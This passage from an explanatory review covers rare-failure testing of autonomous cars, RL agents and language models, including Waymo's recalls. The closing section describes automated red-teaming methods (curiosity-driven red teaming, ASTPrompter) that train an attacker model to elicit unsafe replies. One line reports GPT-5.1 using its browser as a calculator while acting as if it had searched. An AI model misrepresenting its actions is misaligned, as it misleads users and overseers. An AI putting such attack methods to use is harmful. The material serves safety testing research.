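- About 99 teams never see B. They report a rate of about one in a million, half the true figure, with a narrow confidence interval.
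- About one team sees B once. That crash has a weight of about 1, so it adds 1/10,000 to the estimate, and the team reports 101 in a million.

The method is unbiased, so the average of all 100 reports is exactly the true rate, two in a million. Yet nearly every team that uses it is confident in a wrong estimate. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error, because teams calculate it from the weights of only the crashes they have seen. If the proposal had made B impossible, even the average would be too low.

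Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, showed that this kind of failure can happen in practice. They simulated a self-driving car overtaking two others, and built the proposal distribution around a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The estimate didn't converge to the crash rate that naive Monte Carlo gave, probably because the stand-in would have avoided some of the crashes, so the proposal didn't treat the moments leading up to them as critical.

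To fix this, they used several stand-ins with different driving styles. An equal mixture of three gave the right crash rate for all three driving programs they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than naive Monte Carlo. Adjusting the mixture to suit each program took another 35,000 to 49,000 tests and raised that factor to between 43 and 46.

This is a sensible precaution, and it is reassuring that it worked for a program trained by reinforcement learning, which didn't share a formula with any of the stand-ins. The other two programs were easier cases, since one was identical to a stand-in and the other was a recalibrated version of it. A more basic problem is that Yang and colleagues needed the naive answer, which took about 100 million tests, to tell that the cautious stand-in had failed. The method is meant to avoid such a comparison, so a tester with a slow simulator would have to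 rely on the stand-ins being varied enough.

### Autoware's crash rate in 2026

The Michigan group's most recent test covers city driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of the Ann Arbor track, with junctions, traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimate its crash rate at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

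Liu and colleagues put more work into the traffic model this time. Each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to cutting in dangerously, running red lights and other mistakes. They adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled that in real crash records. With only human drivers on the road, the model produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

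That is a much more relevant check than comparing speeds and gaps, but the close match is less impressive than it looks because the calibration was designed to reproduce real crash statistics. A model can also get the total right because its errors cancel out. For example, its drivers might be distracted too often but recover too well. Those errors could offset each other among human drivers but not around a self-driving car that brakes unexpectedly.

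The test also uncovered faults in Autoware. In one, the car tried to plan a new path around a vehicle that was edging into a small roundabout, and got stuck there. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a car facing a red light, because its predictions didn't take traffic lights into account.

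These faults also show a weakness of using a human driver as the stand-in. A person wouldn't normally get stuck in a roundabout, so a model of a person might rate the moments before such a failure as harmless. The proposal would then leave those moments unchanged from normal traffic. Faults as common as Autoware's will still turn up, but a much rarer one might not, like crash B in the earlier example.

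The crash rate leaves out any crash that a perception error would cause, because Liu and colleagues fed Autoware the true positions of all the other vehicles. But they counted crashes that were mainly someone else's fault. Autoware often failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several collisions in roundabouts. When the researchers repeated the test with a real car and virtual traffic, one crash happened because a virtual driver ran a red light.

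The result is convincing evidence that this version of Autoware was far from ready for public roads, since no plausible error in the traffic model would account for a factor of 1,000. But it is weaker evidence about how well importance sampling works, because Autoware's crashes weren't rare. At one crash every 330 miles, naive Monte Carlo would need about 10,000 simulated miles to produce 30 crashes. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need 10 million. Importance sampling would save far more simulation on such a car, but the crashes would also be harder to anticipate, and a missed type of crash could make up a larger share of the total.

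## Using weaker agents' failures to find those of stronger agents

Importance sampling needs a good guess about which conditions lead to failure. The Michigan group based its guess on a model of a human driver, and the cross-entropy method learns from near misses. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) based its guess on earlier versions of the system under test. An agent trained by reinforcement learning fails often early in training and rarely at the end, and its developers can record every failure.

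### Too few failures to learn from

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of *agent*, a program that has learned to act through reinforcement learning. One drove a car in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing and failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester could choose only how each run, or *episode*, started, by setting the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

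Running a finished agent from many starting conditions can produce too few failures to train a classifier that predicts which ones are dangerous. The typical humanoid agent failed only once in about 110,000 episodes, and its whole training took fewer than 300,000. Testing it for as long as it had trained would produce only two or three failures.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy method would fail for the same reason, because each episode shows only whether the agent failed. This argument is less convincing for these two tasks, since the lowest height of the head or the smallest distance to the wall could have served as a miss distance. They also didn't run the comparison.

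### Learning from the agent's own past

Their solution was to train a *failure predictor* on data from the agent's training:

1. During training, record each episode's start, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed. Where training adds random noise to the agent's actions to make it explore, record the amount of noise too.
2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
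3. Train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the start, the stage and the noise.
4. Apply the network to the finished agent. It now gives a predicted chance of failure, f(x), for any start x.

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random starts for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent from the one with the highest f(x). If the agent doesn't fail, the tester draws a new batch and tries again. Screening many starts is fast because computing f(x) takes far less time than running an episode.

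The same predictor can supply a proposal distribution for estimating the failure probability. The tester draws a random start, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws another. Each failure from a kept start has the weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f(x) over ordinary random starts. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes.

In an invented example, one pose in 100 is awkward, and the agent falls from it 1% of the time. From any other pose it falls once in a million episodes, so the overall failure probability is about one in 10,000. If the predictor is accurate, the tester keeps awkward poses with probability 0.1 and other poses with probability 0.001, so about half the episodes start from an awkward pose. Falls become 50 times as common, and estimating the failure probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 39,000 episodes instead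 of 990,000.

The tester uses the square root because the same start can lead to a fall in one episode and not in the next. If the tester kept starts with probability f(x) instead, 99% of the episodes would begin from awkward poses, and the very rare fall from an ordinary pose would have a weight of about 100. In this example, the estimate would then need as many episodes as naive Monte Carlo.

### What the predictor saved

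| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate has to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

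Naive Monte Carlo would have been misleading on the same budget. It would have had a 0.03% chance of finding a fall by the typical humanoid in 33 episodes, and an 87% chance of finding none in 15,000. A tester who saw no falls in 15,000 episodes could have concluded only that the agent fails less than once in 5,000 episodes, a bound 22 times the true rate. A tester who did see a fall would have estimated a rate at least seven times too high. Even after 300,000 episodes, the chance of having seen no falls would have been about one in 15.

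Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of naive Monte Carlo, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so they could not choose among those 36. With the predictor, they could select a version more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

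The savings in time were smaller than the savings in episodes, but still large. Finding a humanoid failure took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours with random starts.

The predictor also helped much more with finding a failure than with estimating the failure probability, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. For the humanoid, it reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, and the number needed to estimate the probability by a factor of 34.

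### Do weak and strong versions fail in the same places?

The method assumes that they do, at least roughly. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for the true chance that version θ of an agent fails from start x:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is how hard the start is for any version, and h(θ) is how prone the version is to failing. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. Mistakes about h do no harm because they multiply every prediction by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proposal distribution. The method does depend on the hardest starts for the early version still being the hardest for the final one.

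Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and Uesato and colleagues didn't directly measure how far the failures of different versions overlap. Their evidence is that the predictor worked. The quick searches show that at least some of the final agent's failures occurred where the predictor rated failure as likely. The estimates of failure probability are a stronger test because they also depend on failures where the predictor rated failure as unlikely. Uesato and colleagues checked these estimates against millions of random episodes (20 million for each humanoid agent) and argue that the predictor must have covered every kind of failure, since neglecting one would make the estimates erratic. However, a predictor that missed half of all failures could still produce estimates within a factor of three. Uesato and colleagues also report an advantage at other tolerances.

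A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, 11 times fewer than with random starts but 300 times more than with the predictor. With one agent, none of the old failures recurred. In the driving task, training had used sharper bends than the tests, so fewer than 20 of the old starts were valid test tracks, and none of these led to a crash. The predictor is useful because an agent can learn to handle the particular starts on which it failed and still fail from similar ones.

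Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, ran an independent test of the predictor on a program that had learned to brake a simulated car. Random search took an average of 30,298 episodes to find each of ten failures, about twice as many as the training had taken. With the predictor, the average was 24. But they also found that the predictor's quality varied widely depending on how training had gone. An agent can get worse as well as better during training, so its earlier failures may be a poor guide to its final ones.

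### When a new version fails in a new way

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A search would almost never try the starts that lead to the new failures, because a start with an average predicted risk has practically no chance of ranking first out of 10,000. The search would keep running the agent from starts the agent has learned to handle. An estimate of the failure probability would still be unbiased as long as f(x) is never zero, but most estimates would be too low, as with crash B in the previous section.

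Uesato and colleagues mention some safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, and the one for the humanoid gives higher predictions for starts unlike any in its data. Testers can also run naive Monte Carlo alongside the predictor and use the Monte Carlo estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst takes twice the computation of naive Monte Carlo alone. Running both is sensible, but it only limits the wasted computation. If the new failure happens once in 110,000 episodes, naive Monte Carlo is unlikely to find it in a practical number of episodes either.

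Another limitation, according to Vardhan and Sztipanovits, is that the predictor doesn't learn from the failures it finds. They instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the starts that had led to failure, drew new starts from it, and could refit it as they found more. This reduced the average from 24 episodes to six. The method probably helps less with new kinds of failure, since it draws starts close to those already known to lead to failure. *CoachNet* (2021) uses a failure predictor during training to give the agent more practice where it is likely to fail.

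These predictors choose only how an episode starts, whereas the search in AST chooses a disturbance at every step. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) studied how to reuse such a search when the system changes. In one of their systems, a car with a blind spot approached a pedestrian. In one series of tests, the blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions, so each version failed less often than the last but in a similar way. In another, the cars were about equally competent but had blind spots in different directions.

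Their method keeps the networks from earlier searches, trains a new one alongside them, and learns how much to rely on each in a given situation. In the tests with the shrinking blind spot, this sometimes reduced training steps more than tenfold. But when they tested it on systems with different failures in a simple grid world, it needed more steps than starting from scratch. They fixed this by letting the search learn a transformation of each old solution, so that a manoeuvre that works against a blind spot on the left could, for example, be mirrored for one on the right. In the grid world, this reduced the steps by up to half.

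The simplest option, retraining only the last layer of the previous network, often led to a worse search than starting from scratch. This matters because a busy testing team might try that option first.

### From weaker to stronger language models

Developers of language models usually have older or smaller models to learn from. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the method of Uesato and colleagues. It uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose which test questions people should label when evaluating the 70-billion-parameter version. It favours questions on which the small model predicts the large one will do badly, and weights the results to keep the estimate of the large model's average error unbiased.

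This typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by about a third compared with choosing questions at random, which is roughly the improvement that 50% more labels would give. The gain is small next to the 14-fold and 34-fold savings for the car and the humanoid, but the method was tested on tasks like classifying film reviews, where failures are common and random sampling already works fairly well. Weak models were less useful guides on harder exam questions. The method also did badly in one case because of wrong labels. Of the 45 questions on which the large model seemed to do worst, three quarters had been labelled incorrectly. Expert reviewers should expect the same problem, since a search for surprising failures will also turn up grading mistakes.

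The evidence on whether weak and strong language models fail alike is mixed. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *CritICL* that small models make much the same mix of reasoning errors on mathematics problems as models of the same family with 70 billion parameters or more. But two models can make the same kinds of error on different questions. Wu and colleagues also put examples of the small models' errors into a large model's prompt as warnings. Choosing warnings to suit each question worked slightly worse than always using the family's most common errors.

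*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate and when they share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. Both results suggest that a new model's immediate predecessor, rather than a much weaker model, is the best guide to its failures.

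Individual failures may not carry over from one model to another. Mitra (2026) found in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* that prompts developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models produced harmful answers 12–34% of the time on that generation, but only 1–8% on others.

OpenAI has a set of real prompts that made its earlier models misbehave, much like the old starting conditions that Uesato and colleagues reran. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, suggests that such prompts are good for finding failures but poor for predicting how common they will be. GPT-5.4 gave harassing answers to 21% of the relevant prompts, compared with 0.06% of ordinary ChatGPT turns. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, though the grading may not be identical.

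Williams and colleagues then looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The old prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, while giving the new model a representative sample of its predecessor's conversations predicted it correctly in 12. Three of the old prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which those prompts never elicited from any model, so they couldn't detect a change.

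Williams and colleagues also describe a new failure, in which GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A predictor trained on earlier models' failures would have had no examples of this. A retrospective test showed that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's replies to ordinary conversations would have found it before release. But this behaviour was fairly common, and they acknowledge that such an audit would probably miss a very rare one.

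## Whether simulated failures match failures on the road

Almost all the driving failures described so far happened only in a simulator. Feng and colleagues tested a real car on a track, but a computer supplied the other traffic. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked for failures in simulation, then staged the same situations on a test track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

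### Describing a scenario and searching it

The system under test was version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on.

Fremont and colleagues described this in Scenic, a programming language for modelling a system's surroundings. A Scenic program can leave some values open and give each a probability distribution, so that it describes a whole family of similar scenes. Three values were open here, and each could fall anywhere in its range with equal probability:

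- The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car does.
- They walk 4 to 7 metres before hesitating.
- They hesitate for 1 to 3 seconds.

A toolkit called VerifAI then picks values, runs the simulator and scores each run against a requirement in temporal logic, much as the tools for the car's transmission do. The requirement was

□ (distance between car and pedestrian > 2.5 metres).

The distance is measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. A run's robustness is the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres. VerifAI can use earlier scores to guide later runs, but here it sampled from the ranges in the Scenic program. About 2% of the 1,294 runs violated the requirement. That rate doesn't estimate how often the car would endanger real pedestrians, because their hesitations aren't spread evenly over a range.

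### Seven cases on the track

The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, and the simulator contained a detailed copy of it. Fremont and colleagues chose two cases that had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that had passed but were similar to failing ones (M1 to M3), and two that had passed and were similar only to safe ones (S1 and S2). They avoided one group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment couldn't easily stage them.

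| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (metres) | Smallest distance in each track run (metres) | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
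| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the track, the car failed in five of the eight runs that had failed in simulation and in one of the 15 that had passed. Simulated failures were therefore about nine times as likely as simulated passes to fail on the track. This is good evidence that the simulator helped to choose the tests, which matters because track time is expensive. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half a day on about 25 runs. If the real car also failed in 2% of random versions of the scenario, the chance of seeing any failure in 23 random runs would have been only 37%.

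The figure of five in eight is very uncertain, though. It is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 90%, and all eight runs came from two cases. In one of the five runs, the car broke the requirement by only 6 centimetres.

Case M3 suggests that miss distance can be a poor guide to which safe cases to re-examine. Of the five cases that were safe in simulation, M3 had the second-largest miss distance, yet it was the one that led to a near miss on the track. Fremont and colleagues had marked it as marginal because similar versions of the scenario failed.

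A failure on the track may also have a different cause from the one in the simulator. F1 failed twice on the track, for different reasons. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other run, the fault was in its planning, which kept switching between yielding and going first. Fremont and colleagues identified these causes from the track data, but don't report why F1 had failed in simulation.

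### Why the track runs differed

Some of the mismatch came from how the tests were staged. The platform that pulled the dummy couldn't start automatically at a set time, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Errors in satellite positioning could also shift the car's starting point.

Fremont and colleagues measured the timing and movements in several track runs, then used these measurements to simulate each run five more times and see how much of the gap remained without these errors. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths, counting one metre or one second as 1. For the four track runs with good position data, the distance between the real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between simulations of the same run.

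Better staging wouldn't have removed the gap between simulation and the road. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't accurately account for a slight slope. The simulated laser scans were also less dense than real ones, and the driving software, Apollo, ran on different computers in the two settings, which can change its timing. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

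### Moving failures between simulators

Track tests are too slow to check hundreds of simulated failures, but a second simulator can check them. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) took this approach with PeVi, a system that uses a car's sensors and camera to warn the driver about pedestrians. They ran it in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and made the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian.

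A genetic algorithm searched each simulator for dangerous situations and returned 400 from each. In all 800, the car hit the pedestrian or came close. A run counted as a failure if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues then ran every situation in the other simulator:

| Where the search found the failures | Failures | Also failures in the other simulator | PeVi detected the pedestrian there | The pedestrian was no longer in danger there |
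|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

The search looked equally successful in both simulators, but nearly all the Pro-SiVIC failures recurred in PreScan, while only a third of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC. An engineer with only one simulator couldn't tell whether most of its failures would recur in the other. Passing in one simulator didn't guarantee passing in the other either, since PeVi missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC in 38 of the 171 situations where it had worked in PreScan.

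Borg and colleagues also summarised each set of failures with a decision tree, and the two trees differed. In PreScan, the main factor was the car's speed, with 181 of the 229 failures above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, it was the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi always failed when the car was going at 72 km/h or more. An engineer should trust this pattern most, though the simulators could still share a mistake.

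Some scores transferred better than others between the two simulators. The pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning zone differed by less than a metre in about 87% of situations. But the time to collision, which PeVi got from the simulated sensors, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the situations moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan and 30% of those moved the other way. Borg and colleagues recommend scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal models, especially its sensor models.

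Sorokin and colleagues found even less overlap with more complete driving programs, so the problem doesn't seem to be peculiar to PeVi.

### Identical runs with different results

Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass in one run and fail in another when nothing has changed. Engineers call such a test *flaky*. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including how simulators calculate physics and draw images, and variations in the timing of programs that run in parallel. The system under test can also vary, for example because its neural network takes slightly longer to respond in one run than in another.

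Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, to be potentially flaky.

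Flaky tests are a particular problem for a search because it picks out the runs that went worst. If ten of 10,000 scenarios always fail, 1,000 fail 5% of the time, and the rest never fail, trying each scenario once would produce about 60 failures, but only 12 or 13 would recur on a second try. A guided search could also waste much of its budget trying to improve on a run that went badly by chance.

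The 2022 study discarded flaky tests. But in this example, if all the scenarios are equally common, the flaky ones cause five times as many failures as the reliable ones. Those failures make up most of the risk if the randomness comes from the driving program, but they may not occur on the road at all if it comes from the simulator. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so the variation had to come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. They suggest that a case with very variable results may reveal an undesirable sensitivity in the driving program.

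Rerunning tests helps but takes more simulation time. Borg and colleagues found that a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached PeVi, so they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes how Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a few runs whether a test is flaky.

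Some search methods, such as the tree search used for ACAS X, replay random seeds. This works only if the same seeds always lead to the same state, and with software like Apollo they might not.

### Simulators as safety evidence

One way to use an imperfect simulator is to combine it with another. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping program in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a digital twin, a third and more specific simulation, better than either did alone. This approach should reduce false alarms, but it risks missing real failures that only one simulator can produce. Requiring a second simulator to reproduce each failure would have ruled out 151 of the 229 failures that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan.

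In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible, including by checking it against physical tests. The physical tests must be repeated for the check to mean much. If Fremont and colleagues had staged F1 only once, they would have been as likely to conclude that the simulator was right as that it was wrong.

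### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has long relied on simulation as well as road testing, but its cars still make mistakes on public roads. In autumn 2025, some stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, then drove past it while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus and drive the car out of the way.

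Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November the company had installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

In the filing, Waymo explains what the car did wrong, but not why testing before the release failed to catch it. The simulations may have left out this kind of encounter. They may have included it, but with a bus or surrounding traffic that didn't trigger the mistaken prediction. Or the car may have driven past a simulated bus without the test counting it as a failure.

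Rarity alone is an unconvincing explanation. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time. Twelve citations in just over seven weeks is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, and the true incident rate was higher because not every incident led to a citation. Naive Monte Carlo would have a 95% chance of producing at least one such incident in about four million simulated miles, if the simulator reproduced the conditions faithfully and the test recognised the violation.

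That last condition is easy to overlook. None of these incidents was a collision, so a search that used the distance to other road users as its miss distance might not have flagged them. The tester would have to add a separate requirement, such as never passing a school bus whose stop arm is out.

The problem continued after the correction. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, followed up with the company about that request. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

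The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A simulation of the driving software alone could not have produced this failure. The tester would have to treat the assistant's answers as disturbances and allow for wrong ones, just as a realistic test of ACAS X would have to include pilots who ignore its advice.

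In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and the later incidents may have other causes, like the one in January. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But Waymo had reported "successful validation" of the correction before installing it, without describing the tests, and those tests don't seem to have covered enough.

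### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The second problem appeared in spring 2026. In April six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on the freeway. On 18 May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Nobody was hurt in the 13 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

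In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the fault may be that the car did not recognise the construction zone, that it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

These faults call for different tests. A simulator has to model signs and cones in realistic detail to show that a car can't recognise them. A test that gave the software the cones' true positions, as Liu and colleagues did with vehicles, would hide a failure to recognise them. A simpler simulator could expose the wrong priority, but only in a scenario that combined a closure with another hazard. Waymo doesn't say whether its simulations left out such closures, represented them badly or judged the car's behaviour by the wrong standard.

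Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software to recognise closures better and give them more priority, and returned to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars drove into a coned-off construction zone a few days later. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

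California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo had 13 real incidents to build tests from by the time it returned to freeways in June. The recurrences suggest that fixing known examples of a failure isn't enough to fix the whole class. Uesato and colleagues found the same thing when they reran old failures on a trained agent. We can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether the June update helped, because Waymo hasn't said how many closures its cars handled correctly before and after it.

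### Fewer injuries, but still failures

These incidents should be weighed against a low rate of injuries. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. The analysis is the company's own, but a difference that large over so many miles would be hard to explain by chance.

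It is much less informative about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

The injury figure is also a poor measure of the two faults. The school-bus incidents in the first recall and the entries into closed lanes caused no collisions, so they don't count as injury crashes, however dangerous they might have been. The figure is an average over many software versions. The release that caused the first school-bus recall was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles at the fleet's pace at the time. That is about 6% of the total miles, so even a substantial rise in injury crashes during those months would barely have changed the average.

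## Adaptive stress testing applied to a language model

Developers of language models often look for failures by *red teaming*, or writing prompts intended to make a model misbehave. This is slow to do by hand, so researchers have trained other models to write the prompts. Early versions rewarded these models only for getting toxic replies, and they tended to repeat the few prompts that worked. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a reward for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording or meaning, much like the bonus for dissimilar failures at the pedestrian crossing. They also penalised unnatural language, but only to prevent gibberish. They aimed to find as many failures as possible, whereas AST looks for the most likely ones.

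Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ASTPrompter*, applied AST to text. One of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on the stress tests of ACAS X. The parts correspond as follows:

| | Aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | ACAS X | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Disturbance | Pilots' manoeuvres | Text from a second model, the *attacker* |
| Disturbance model | A flight model fitted to radar data | The tested model's own probability for the attacker's text |
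| Failure | A near mid-air collision | A reply that the judge, Llama Guard 3, rates as unsafe |
| Miss distance | Smallest separation | The judge's estimate of the chance that the reply is unsafe |

The tested model was *untuned*, meaning it had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests as a chatbot does. Each test started with an ordinary Reddit conversation that the judge had rated as safe. The attacker added text, the tested model continued it, and the two alternated for three turns.

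### Scoring the attacker's text

At each turn, the attacker's text earns

α × U(reply) + ζ × U(text and reply together) − γ × log(perplexity of the text).

U is the judge's estimate of the chance that something is unsafe, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The second term is meant for cases where the text and the reply are harmless separately but unsafe together.

*Perplexity* measures how hard a text is to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or part of a word, given everything before it. For a text of n tokens,

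perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/80 and 1/100, their product is 1/160,000 and the perplexity is 20. The text is as hard to predict as if each token came from 20 equally likely options. The negative logarithm of perplexity is the average log-probability per token, and it replaces the log-likelihoods in the aircraft reward.

The aircraft reward adds up the log-likelihoods, but the language-model reward averages them. A 40-token text with a perplexity of 25 therefore scores better than a 10-token text with a perplexity of 30, although it is about 10⁴¹ times less likely. Averaging is reasonable, since a sum would favour very short texts, but it means the best-scoring failure needn't be the most likely one.

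The aircraft reward gives failures a bonus large enough to outweigh any difference in likelihood, whereas in the language-model reward the weight γ sets the trade-off between failure and likelihood. At γ = 0.25, the value used for the main results, doubling the perplexity lowers the reward by 0.17 points, while the judge's score for the reply can raise it by up to one point.

### Training on ranked pairs

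The attacker starts as a copy of the tested model and learns as follows:

1. Given a conversation, the attacker writes two different continuations, and the tested model replies to each.
2. The reward ranks the two attempts.
3. Each attempt becomes the start of another turn, with two new continuations. Three turns produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 ranked pairs.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the better text in each pair and less likely to write the worse one.
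5. The improved attacker generates new pairs, and the process repeats.

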